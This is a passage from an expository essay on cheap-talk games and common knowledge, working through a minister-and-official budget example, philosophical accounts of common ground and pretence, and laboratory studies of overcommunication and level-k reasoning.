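| Both keep the old code | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 |
| Both switch to equal thirds | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.167, 0.500, 0.833 | 0.0093 |
| Only the official switches | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0293 |
| The official adjusts to his old reading | 0.183, 0.517 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0143 |

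The sender and receiver would both do much better if they switched to equal thirds together. If the sender switches alone, the result is nearly twice as bad as if she had changed nothing. Her best choice is to keep using the words almost as before, as though her bias were still 1/20 and everyone knew it.

Similar damage can result if one player reasons more deeply than the other, as when the level-40 minister in Miura and Yamashita's chain of types meets a level-0 official.

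However, the need for a shared reading gives the players a reason to follow a convention, even one that doesn't fit the game. Here they act as if a bias that no longer exists were common knowledge. They can also improve on the convention without any beliefs about the game. If the minister later finds out how high the risks really were, he will notice that her words now cover slightly higher risks, and he will raise his spending to 0.092, 0.350 and 0.758. She will then move her cutoffs up again. If they continue like this, her cutoffs will gradually reach equal thirds, even if he never hears about the budget.

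### An assumption that nothing contradicts

Halpern and Moses proposed a test for when people can safely treat something as common knowledge although it isn't. They begin with a rule that assigns beliefs to each participant on the basis of that participant's history, meaning everything he or she has observed so far. Let R be the set of all possible runs. The rule is internally knowledge consistent if R contains a smaller set of runs, R′, that meets two conditions:

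1. In every run in R′, all the beliefs that the rule assigns are true.
2. For every participant i and every point (r, t) in R, there is a point (r′, t′) in R′ at which i has the same history, so that h(i, r, t) = h(i, r′, t′).

The second condition means that everything anyone ever observes could also have been observed in a run where the assumed beliefs were true. For the muddy children, R′ contains the runs in which they all take in their father's announcement at exactly the same instant. In reality they never do, but as long as no child can discover the difference, they can all reason as if the announcement had become common knowledge.

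Halpern and Moses apply the same idea to R2 and D2, the two processors whose messages arrive either immediately or after ε seconds. Under what they call an eager rule, R2 treats a message as common knowledge on sending it, and D2 does so on receiving it. R2 may therefore be wrong for up to ε seconds. Database designers call such an interval a "window of vulnerability" because sites may hold inconsistent records until they have all updated.

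Whether the eager rule passes the test depends on what else the processors can observe. It passes if D2 never replies. But suppose D2 always replies at once, and ε is one second. If the reply reaches R2 two seconds after the original message left, R2 can work out that the message took a full second. That history is impossible in a run where the eager beliefs were true from the start, so the rule fails.

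If the minister assumes the three-word equilibrium, none of the three words can surprise him unless he later learns the true risk. If he learns that the risk was 0.45 when she wrote "high", he knows that something is wrong, because in that equilibrium she writes "high" only when the risk is above 0.467.

People can lose money by acting on an assumption they have no way to refute. Suppose a minister believes every figure he receives, and an official always adds 0.05. When she sees a risk of 0.40 she writes 0.45, which is also what an honest official would write if the risk were 0.45. If nobody measures the risk again, the minister will overspend every year and see nothing to make him suspicious.

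This arrangement does not meet Halpern and Moses's definition, because their second condition also covers the official. She knows that she saw 0.40 and wrote 0.45, and no run with honest reports contains that history. But the minister can't check whether the condition holds for her, so the test is more useful to someone who designs or studies a whole system than to a player who sees only part of it.

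### Being there together

The minister can check more when he and the official are in the same room. The psychologists Clark and Marshall considered presence at the same event a good basis for common knowledge. In an example from Gonczarowski and Moses, two people who meet at a café conclude at once that they have common knowledge of their meeting, because they are sitting at the same table.

Like the waiter and the guest with gravy on her gown, they can reach this conclusion without working through the levels. As Lederman explains it, the scene includes the fact that both people know the scene. At the café, it also includes the table, the two faces and the fact that both people are awake and looking. Each person can confirm all of this at a glance.

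Halpern and Moses's Theorem 8 implies that the two don't have common knowledge in the strict sense, because they may notice each other at slightly different instants. Gonczarowski and Moses blame the usual definition of common knowledge rather than the inference that the two have it, and their own definition allows that inference. They add that even under the usual definition, it is hard to say why people in an online meeting shouldn't act as if what someone said at the start were common knowledge.

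Lederman's objection is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on time. His dissertation contains an earlier version of the toy-boat argument, with a sapling that is 5 feet 10 inches tall and only has to be taller than 6 inches. The contestants' doubts again form a chain that leads to heights below 6 inches.

A natural reply is that the chain must stop somewhere, since nobody mistakes a tree for a seedling. But if it stopped at 7 inches, the contestants would need perfect eyesight for heights just above 7 inches, so that a sapling of 7.00001 inches never looked shorter than 7 to either of them. And if the hosts had asked about 8 inches instead of 6, the contestants would have pressed their buttons just as confidently, even though the chain would have continued below 8 inches.

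The contestants are right to press in either case. Being there together is therefore a good reason for them to act as if they had common knowledge, even if Lederman is correct that it doesn't produce any.

For the official and the minister, the main difficulty is that nobody can see a bias. They can listen together as a clerk reads out a budget order, but they can't observe the official's motives together. Their shared knowledge of her motives comes from Clark and Marshall's other source, membership of a community. Everyone in government knows that departments like larger budgets, so the minister knows which way the official's figures are likely to lean, but not whether b is 0.05 or 0.10.

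### What a conversation takes for granted

People also create shared assumptions as they talk. *Uncommon Knowledge* gives the example of someone who explains that she will miss a meeting because she is picking up her sister from the airport. Her listeners may not have known that she had a sister, but they usually carry on as if they had known all along, without objecting or asking for proof.

In Stalnaker's theory of conversation, the common ground is the information that the participants treat as shared. A speaker presupposes something if she takes it to be part of the common ground. Listeners accommodate her when they notice that she has presupposed something new and adjust their assumptions to match. If the official begins a letter with "Now that our budget is fixed", she presupposes that the minister knows about the order. If he accommodates her, they can go on as if the order had been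 common knowledge from the start, without the endless confirmations they would otherwise need.

Stalnaker gives the common ground the same infinite structure as common knowledge. In his 1998 and 2002 papers, something is common ground if the participants commonly believe that they accept it. In his 2014 book, they must commonly accept it, meaning that each accepts it, accepts that the others accept it, and so on. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues for a minimal alternative, in which something is common ground if all the participants accept it. On this view, a speaker presupposes something if she accepts it and believes that the others do too.

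He supports this by imagining a community whose members cannot think about what others believe they believe others believe. On Stalnaker's theory, these people could not make assertions, but they would probably talk to each other normally.

In another example, Sam leaves his wife a note about a device that a neighbour has set to destroy their house at noon, either today or tomorrow depending on a coin toss. She will arrive at one o'clock today, so she can read the note only if the house is still standing. Sam doesn't believe it will be, so he doesn't believe she will read the note, and its contents cannot be commonly believed. Yet if she finds the note, it will tell her what he wanted her to know, just as any other note would.

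The minimal theory also helps explain why players act as if the game were common knowledge. Lederman suggests that people in conversation try to accept whatever the others accept. If they succeed, a speaker can tell what to take for granted by consulting her own assumptions, without thinking about anyone else's beliefs, let alone their beliefs about hers.

But accepting something in conversation does not commit anyone to acting on it. During a meeting, the minister may politely accept that the official has no interest in the size of the budget, then mark down her figures back at his desk. He uses what he has accepted to interpret her words, but decides how much to spend based on what he believes. He also has good reason to be careful about accommodation, since a biased official could begin her letter with "Now that our budget is fixed" as easily as an unbiased one. The common ground therefore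 better explains why they agree on which valley the report is about than why he trusts its figures.

### When taking figures at face value pays

The minister sometimes does better to trust the official's figures even though he shouldn't believe them. Her bias is 1/20, but he treats it as zero and spends whatever figure she writes. She therefore writes θ + 0.05 and gets exactly the spending she wants. He overspends by 0.05, so his loss is b², or 0.0025. The author calculated this loss from the payoffs of the flood game, ignoring the top of the scale, where the official has no room to exaggerate. Including it would reduce his loss slightly.

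| How the minister treats the report | His expected loss | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Plays the three-word equilibrium | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Takes the figure at face value | 0.0025 | 0 |

Both do far better when the minister is credulous. In the three-word equilibrium, his spending is right on average but often badly wrong in a particular year because her words are so vague. When he is credulous, his spending is wrong by the same small amount every year.

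The result does not depend on this particular bias. In an equilibrium with N words, his expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Whenever her words are informative (N ≥ 2), this is more than the b² he would lose by believing her figures. Above a bias of 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling, but he still does better by believing her until the bias reaches about 0.289.

Bauch and Foerster (2025), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, point out that a receiver who takes messages at face value has in effect delegated the decision to the sender. They cite Wouter Dessein's 2002 proof that receivers prefer delegation to cheap talk when the conflict of interest is small. A credulous minister who keeps the power to set the budget but never changes the official's figure gets the same result as one who openly lets her set it.

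That power makes the arrangement fragile, because once he knows that she adds 0.05, he can subtract it and reduce his loss from 0.0025 to zero. She will then exaggerate more to offset his discount, as in the original example, until he can learn nothing from her figures. At best they can then return to three words and a loss of 0.0159, so he will have given up a good arrangement for one year of slightly better spending.

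If they expect to work together for a long time, this prospect may be enough to stop the minister from discounting the official's figures. Suppose that after he discounts a figure once, they use the three words for ever. He gains 0.0025 in the first year and loses about 0.0134 in every later one. Discounting is worthwhile only if he values each year less than about 16% as much as the year before. The official has no temptation to change anything, since she already gets what she wants. So if the minister has ordinary patience, the pretence that she is unbiased can be stable even if both know that it is a pretence.

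It can also survive among strangers if some ministers are credulous. Suppose half of them are, and the official cannot tell which kind she is writing to. If she adds 0.10, credulous ministers spend 0.05 more than she would like, and the others, who subtract 0.10, spend 0.05 less. She cannot improve on this. The credulous ministers lose 0.01, while the others learn the exact risk and lose nothing. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found the same pattern in a fuller model with a chance that the receiver is naive. The sender inflates her language and the receiver's action is biased, but the sender conveys more precise information than she could to an audience certain to be strategic.

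Every minister in this example would rather see through her than believe her, and as more of them learn to do so, the arrangement becomes harder to sustain. If a share q of ministers believes her, she adds b/q to the true figure. When only one in ten does, she would have to add 0.50, which would put her report above the top of the 0-to-1 scale whenever the true figure exceeds 0.50.

A dislike of lying can also stop the exaggeration from growing. If the official dislikes misstating the figure as much as she dislikes an equally large error in spending, she stops at adding 0.05, and the minister subtracts it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses the general case and finds that senders almost always exaggerate. However much they dislike lying, some senders with different information send the same message at the top of the range, so the receiver never learns everything.

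Credulity is dangerous for the minister when the official's bias may be large. In an earlier example, there was a 1/5 chance that the official wanted maximum spending whatever the risk, and otherwise she was unbiased. A credulous minister loses nothing if she is unbiased but an average of 1/3 if she is not, so his expected loss is about 0.067. He could have kept it to about 0.032 by treating her reports with suspicion. Pretending that an official is unbiased is therefore reasonable if her bias is certainly small, but it can lead to large losses if a few officials want maximum spending whatever the risk.

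Senders may even try to make receivers more trusting. In *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, Zhou (2022) lets the sender raise the probability that the receiver is naive, at a cost. If receivers can observe the probability she chooses, they can benefit from this and she may reveal everything, but she conveys less information if they can't.

### Who gains from naivety?

In the flood game, credulity helps the minister because exaggeration by a fixed amount loses less information than vague words. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the same contrast in social networks. A sender whose receivers take messages at face value sends an exaggerated figure, cut off only at the ends of the scale. With the same aims, she sends only intervals if receivers interpret her messages as Bayesians.

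In a paper first circulated in 2024, Bauch and Foerster include a case in which naivety may help or harm the receiver. A politician offers voters an interpretation of her public record. Suppose the record contains two successes and one failure, and only she knows which of the three reflect her ability and which were luck. The right estimate of her ability is 3/5 if all three reflect it, 2/3 if only one success does, 3/4 if only the two successes do, and 1/2 if none does. She would like the voters' estimate to exceed the right one by a small amount, between 0.05 and 0.075.

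Strategic voters know this. In the most informative equilibrium, the politician sends the same message whether the truth is 3/5, 2/3 or 3/4, and the voters respond with 3/4, because that interpretation makes the record most likely. Naive voters adopt any interpretation she offers that fits the record at least as well as the true one. If the truth is 3/5, she persuades them of 2/3, which both she and they prefer to 3/4. But if the truth is 1/2, strategic voters learn it, while naive ones end up at 3/5. A voter who does not know the truth therefore cannot tell whether it is better to be naive. The politician never does worse with naive voters than with strategic ones.

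If the sum of the players' payoffs is fixed, one player can gain only if the other loses. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) compares naive and sophisticated receivers in a model of this kind, so the receiver loses whatever the sender gains from the receiver's naivety. Simplistic beliefs can also make the receiver harder to persuade, and then he benefits. In the flood game, both players can gain from the receiver's credulity because it lets them use information that vague language would otherwise waste.

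### Pretending not to know

People sometimes pretend to share less knowledge than they do, as well as more. Lederman quotes an example from the philosopher Jane Heal, in which two friends are having dinner and one of them drops a piece of potato on the table. He tries to retrieve it unnoticed. His friend sees, but pretends not to in order to spare his feelings. Heal contrasts this with a loud quarrel at the next table, when one friend catches the other's eye and grimaces. Both friends know about both events, but only the quarrel is openly acknowledged.

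In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses this difference to explain why people hint. A man who invites a friend up for coffee late in the evening may mean it as a sexual proposition, and she may understand this when she declines. But she can still wonder whether he realises that she understood, and he can wonder whether she thinks he took her answer literally. They can therefore continue as friends. If he had propositioned her in plain words, they would have common knowledge of it, and neither could go on as if nothing had happened.

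Pinker's explanation may not need infinitely many levels of knowledge. In Heal's example, knowledge already fails at the second level, since the friend who dropped the potato doesn't know that the other one saw it. Lederman's dissertation makes a similar point about Michael Chwe's argument that English kings toured their realm to create common knowledge of who was king. The argument would work just as well if the tours only gave more people a few more levels of mutual knowledge.

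People can sometimes ignore a fact even when it is in the open. Lederman imagines a smart party where the hostess has toothpaste on her forehead. All the guests can see it, and they can see each other seeing it, but they talk as if it weren't there. They refuse to make the toothpaste part of the common ground, and their politeness doesn't depend on any doubt about what the others know. The friends in Pinker's example might manage something similar after a plain proposition, though it would take both of them more effort.

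The credulous minister has a practical reason for the same tact. Suppose he has worked out that the official adds 0.05 to every figure, and he accepts the exaggeration in exchange for exact information. If he tells her that he knows, she may wonder whether he is about to start subtracting it, and add a little more to be safe. He would then have to subtract something. She may well suspect that he noticed years ago, but as long as neither mentions it, she can keep adding 0.05 and he can keep spending the amount she reports.

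## What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, some receivers are as trusting as this minister, and many senders are more honest than equilibrium allows. Experimenters usually announce the payoffs to everyone at the start, so most of these studies show what people do when the game is as close to common knowledge as a laboratory can make it. A smaller group of experiments varies how public the information is.

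### Senders who give too much away

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed this secret number only to the sender. She sent the receiver a message of the form "The number I received is 7", which didn't have to be true. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. He earned 110 points if his choice matched the secret number, and fewer the further away it was. She earned most if his choice exceeded the secret number by her bias, b.

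The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. They took both roles, and no two played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. The experimenters announced the payoffs publicly and showed them in tables on every screen.

With these numbers, honest reporting is an equilibrium when b is 0.5, and babbling is the only equilibrium when b is 4. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the students did. A correlation of 1 means two things move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

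| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Secret number and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Communication gets worse as the bias grows, which is the theory's main prediction. But at every bias above 0.5, messages revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. Economists call this overcommunication.

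The extra trust did not help receivers when b was 4. They earned 65.8 points on average, although they could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The messages were still informative, since Cai and Wang's counts of the secret numbers behind each message imply that a receiver who knew those counts could have earned about 77. For example, when senders wrote "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, because senders who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5 and many asked for it directly. The average secret number behind this message was 3.25, but receivers chose 4.3 on average.

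Senders gained roughly what receivers lost, so the average for all players was 51.4 points, close to the predicted 50.5. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the students were playing the equilibrium.

Cai and Wang also ran a session in which the sender's information was sometimes wrong, to see whether receivers were just deferring to an expert. Overcommunication was about as strong as before. It also did not clearly fade over 31 rounds with b equal to 4.

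### Reasoning a few steps from the truth

Vincent Crawford, who co-developed the original cheap-talk model, proposed in 2003 that people reason about messages in a few steps, starting from honesty. This "level-k" account works like the earlier series of replies to a naive minister. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes her. A level-1 sender names the action she wants, a level-1 receiver discounts her message, a level-2 sender exaggerates further to compensate, and so on.

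In many other games, theorists assume that level-0 players choose at random. Cai and Wang point out that this would not work here, because a sender who picks messages at random is already playing the babbling equilibrium.

The next table shows the steps for a version of the game in which the secret number, the message and the action each range from 1 to 5 and the bias is 1. It comes from *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009).

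| Level | Messages for secret numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Actions after messages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Equilibrium | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |

A level-1 sender who sees a 2 wants the receiver to choose 3, so she writes "3". A level-2 sender expects the receiver to subtract 1, so she writes "4". At each higher level, more secret numbers share the message "5", until only a secret number of 1 has its own message, which is the most informative equilibrium. Players who stop at a lower level reveal more than they would in that equilibrium, which produces overcommunication.

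Players can stop reasoning early even when they have no doubt about the payoffs. A level-1 sender who has heard the experimenter announce her bias can still expect the receiver to believe her, like the official who thought the minister simply copied her figure into the budget.

Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their participants to one of these types. A model that combined the types in those proportions, with some random error, matched the payoffs and correlations in the data quite well. But so did a rival model, quantal response equilibrium, in which players are right on average about how others behave but make mistakes when choosing their own best reply. Messages and actions alone therefore give only moderate support to the idea that people reason in steps.

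### What senders look at

Wang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by recording senders' eye movements. They recruited 60 students at the California Institute of Technology, 36 of whom played the main version of the experiment in groups of six for 45 rounds, changing partners each round. The bias was 0, 1 or 2. Receivers knew the bias, but the senders whose eyes were tracked had to work it out from a table of payoffs on their screens.

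Senders again overcommunicated when the bias was 2. Babbling was the only equilibrium, but the correlation between secret numbers and messages was 0.34. Of the 17 senders whose types Wang and colleagues list, one told the truth, four fitted level 1, three fitted level 2, four fitted equilibrium, four responded best to what receivers actually did, and one fitted no type.

Each type of sender should need to look at different payoffs. A level-1 sender needs to look at what she would get if the receiver chose the secret number or the number she wants. A level-2 sender should also look at the payoff one step further along. Among the senders whose eye movements were tracked, six had sent messages that fitted level 1 or level 2. For five of those six, the eye movements fitted the same level best.

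This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the messages, but it is weaker than it seems. Senders had to compare the first two payoffs to discover their bias, so anyone who understood the task would have looked at them. Only the extra looks at level 2 clearly show further reasoning, and only two of the six senders were at that level.

Senders also spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true secret number as at those for any other number. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", a failure to think like someone who doesn't know the secret. But senders may already have expected a particular response to each message, in which case they needed only the payoffs for the true number. They would need the others to work out the receiver's response from scratch, as the theory assumes they do. The eye movements therefore suggest that most senders start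 with an expectation of how receivers behave, much as Lederman's habit explanation predicts.

People may also overcommunicate because they dislike lying. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues favour the effort explanation, partly because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies when the bias was 2. If concern for the receiver had been holding senders back, we would expect those senders to tell smaller lies.

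Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and found similar overcommunication. They also gave the same participants a simpler game with three secret numbers, and behaviour came closer to equilibrium. That fits the idea that people don't reach equilibrium because the reasoning is hard. A dislike of lying may still matter, since it would give people a reason to start from the truth.

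In an earlier version of the eye-tracking experiment, 12 pairs of students stayed together and kept the same roles throughout. Their messages were more honest, with a correlation of about 0.5 when the bias was 2. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the pairs played together repeatedly. The credulous minister's arrangement with the official also depends on repeated play, since each of them has something to lose next year.

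### A bias that only the sender knows

In all these experiments, the receiver knew the sender's bias. Minozzi and Woon (2016) instead had two senders, each with a privately known bias, send messages to one receiver at the same time. Equilibrium again predicted behaviour poorly. Senders consistently exaggerated, and their messages still revealed more than equilibrium predicted.

Unlike Cai and Wang, Minozzi and Woon found that behaviour changed with experience. Over time, exaggeration increased and communication broke down. They report that neither reasoning in steps nor learning about others' behaviour could fully explain this, and that a naive kind of exaggeration fitted the data better. The result resembles the original flood game, in which the official inflates her figures more and more as the minister learns to discount them.

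The private biases may not explain the unravelling, because the experiment also differed from Cai and Wang's in having two competing senders and many more possible messages. A fair test would change only what the receiver knows about the bias, but it would still cover only the receiver's uncertainty about the sender. To test uncertainty about beliefs, an experimenter would also have to leave the sender unsure of what the receiver believed about her.

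### Loudspeakers, messengers and advice

Experimenters have varied higher-order knowledge more directly in coordination games, where two people gain by taking a risk together. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, describe earlier studies in which participants imagined they were hunters who could either try to meet and catch large prey together or safely hunt small prey alone. More of them chose to hunt together when a smoke signal had revealed the large prey to both hunters than when the news had passed through a series of one-way messages.

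In another experiment, people were also more likely to attempt the risky option when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both players or when each had learned them separately.

In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) studied a game in which each player chooses how much effort to make, and the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least. Everyone does best if they all work hard, but a player who works hard while another does not wastes the effort. When a group finished, its members left advice for the players who replaced them. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared advice that was private, almost common knowledge and common knowledge, and found that making it common knowledge was what helped groups reach the best outcome.

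Other results suggest that less than common knowledge may be enough. In a similar two-player game, with 13 rounds and changing partners, one group saw a suggestion on their own screens to choose the best outcome. A second group also forwarded the suggestion to their partners and received a notice that the partners had read it. A third group heard the experimenter read it aloud. All three groups chose the efficient action more often than a group given no suggestion, even though the first group had only the lowest level of mutual knowledge.

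These findings are compatible if people need enough confidence in their partners rather than a particular number of levels. A suggestion on a screen may give two people enough confidence to coordinate, while a larger group may need a public announcement because one hesitant member can let down the rest. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in more than the number of players.

Unlike the hunters, the official and the minister don't have to act at the same time. Evidence that a public signal helps the hunters is therefore weak evidence that one would help the minister interpret the official's report.

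### What people think a public event reveals

Even among hunters, a public signal could work without anyone thinking about what others know. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of corals, which release their eggs and sperm together when the moon is full. The researchers therefore asked people directly what the witnesses to an event would know about each other.

In their first study, 60 participants read short stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one version, the two are watering their garden together when a car crashes in front of them. In another, only Edward sees the crash, and Sally's roommate tells her about it and says that Edward saw it. In a third, each learns privately that the other knows. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash".

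When the two characters had seen the event together, participants were on average 88% certain that Edward knew about it. For thoughts with two, four and six levels of nested knowledge, the averages were 76%, 74% and 73%. If people worked through the levels one by one, we would expect their confidence to fall much faster. It seems more likely that they recognised that the event was public and inferred the higher levels from that.

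To test this further, the researchers showed participants a sentence with 18 nested levels of knowledge, which nobody could be expected to follow. They then asked which of three commentators the participants agreed with. The first thought the characters would have such knowledge however many levels there were, the second thought they would not, and the third thought there was no way to tell. After a public event, 63% agreed with the first. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee in a library. The share who agreed with the first commentator was 89.5% when the guards could see each other, and 17.5% when neither knew that the other had seen the spill.

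These judgments fit Lewis's account of common knowledge better than the strict account, since the question was whether the characters had reason to believe something at every level. Lederman could accept the results and reply that people are wrong about what public events give them reason to believe.

The participants were wrong in some cases. When the guards could not see each other, participants still gave a certainty of 30% to 36% to thoughts that the guards had no grounds for. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake when they assumed that a character with one-sided information would have two levels of nested belief, and the third noticed the error.

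Such errors could help explain why people act as if a game were common knowledge when it isn't. An official who knows that the minister has heard about her fixed budget may also assume that he knows she knows. But De Freitas and colleagues measured judgments about fictional characters, and their participants had no money at stake.

### What public instructions leave untested

Experimenters read instructions aloud because they want to test one thing at a time. If participants knew different things about the payoffs, a departure from equilibrium could come from faulty reasoning or from doubts about the game, and the experimenter couldn't tell which. Public instructions make faulty reasoning a more likely explanation, but leave the effect of doubts about the game unexamined. We therefore cannot infer from Cai and Wang's results how much worse their students would have communicated if each had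 learned the payoffs in private.

Reading the instructions aloud also doesn't guarantee that everyone understands them. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 9 of the original 69 participants from their first study because they had failed basic questions about the story they had just read. A student who listens carefully to the instructions for a cheap-talk game therefore has some reason to doubt that everyone else in the room has understood them.

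The level-k account does predict what would happen if the instructions were private, because players at each level use only some of the information in them:

- A level-1 sender needs to know only her own bias, since she expects the receiver to believe her.
- A level-1 receiver needs to know the sender's bias.
- A level-2 sender also needs to know what the receiver thinks her bias is.
- A level-2 receiver also needs to know what she thinks he thinks it is.

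Of the 17 senders in the eye-tracking experiment, the five at level 0 or level 1 should therefore send the same messages whatever they hear about the receiver's instructions. The three at level 2 should change their messages if they learn that the receiver is mistaken about their bias, but doubts at higher levels should not affect them. The four who responded to receivers' actual behaviour could learn what they needed from experience. Only the four equilibrium players would have a use for levels beyond the second, and in this game they could reach their strategy with one more step than level 2.

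An experimenter could test this by giving every pair the same payoffs and changing only what players hear about each other's instructions. The first group would hear the bias announced publicly. In the second, each player would learn it privately and be told that the other had too. In the third, the sender would be told that the receiver might have been given the wrong figure. If the level-k account is right, the first two groups should behave almost identically and only the third should differ much. Senders in Thaler's experiment on political questions, described earlier, changed their messages according to what they thought receivers would believe, which suggests that the difference would be large enough to detect.
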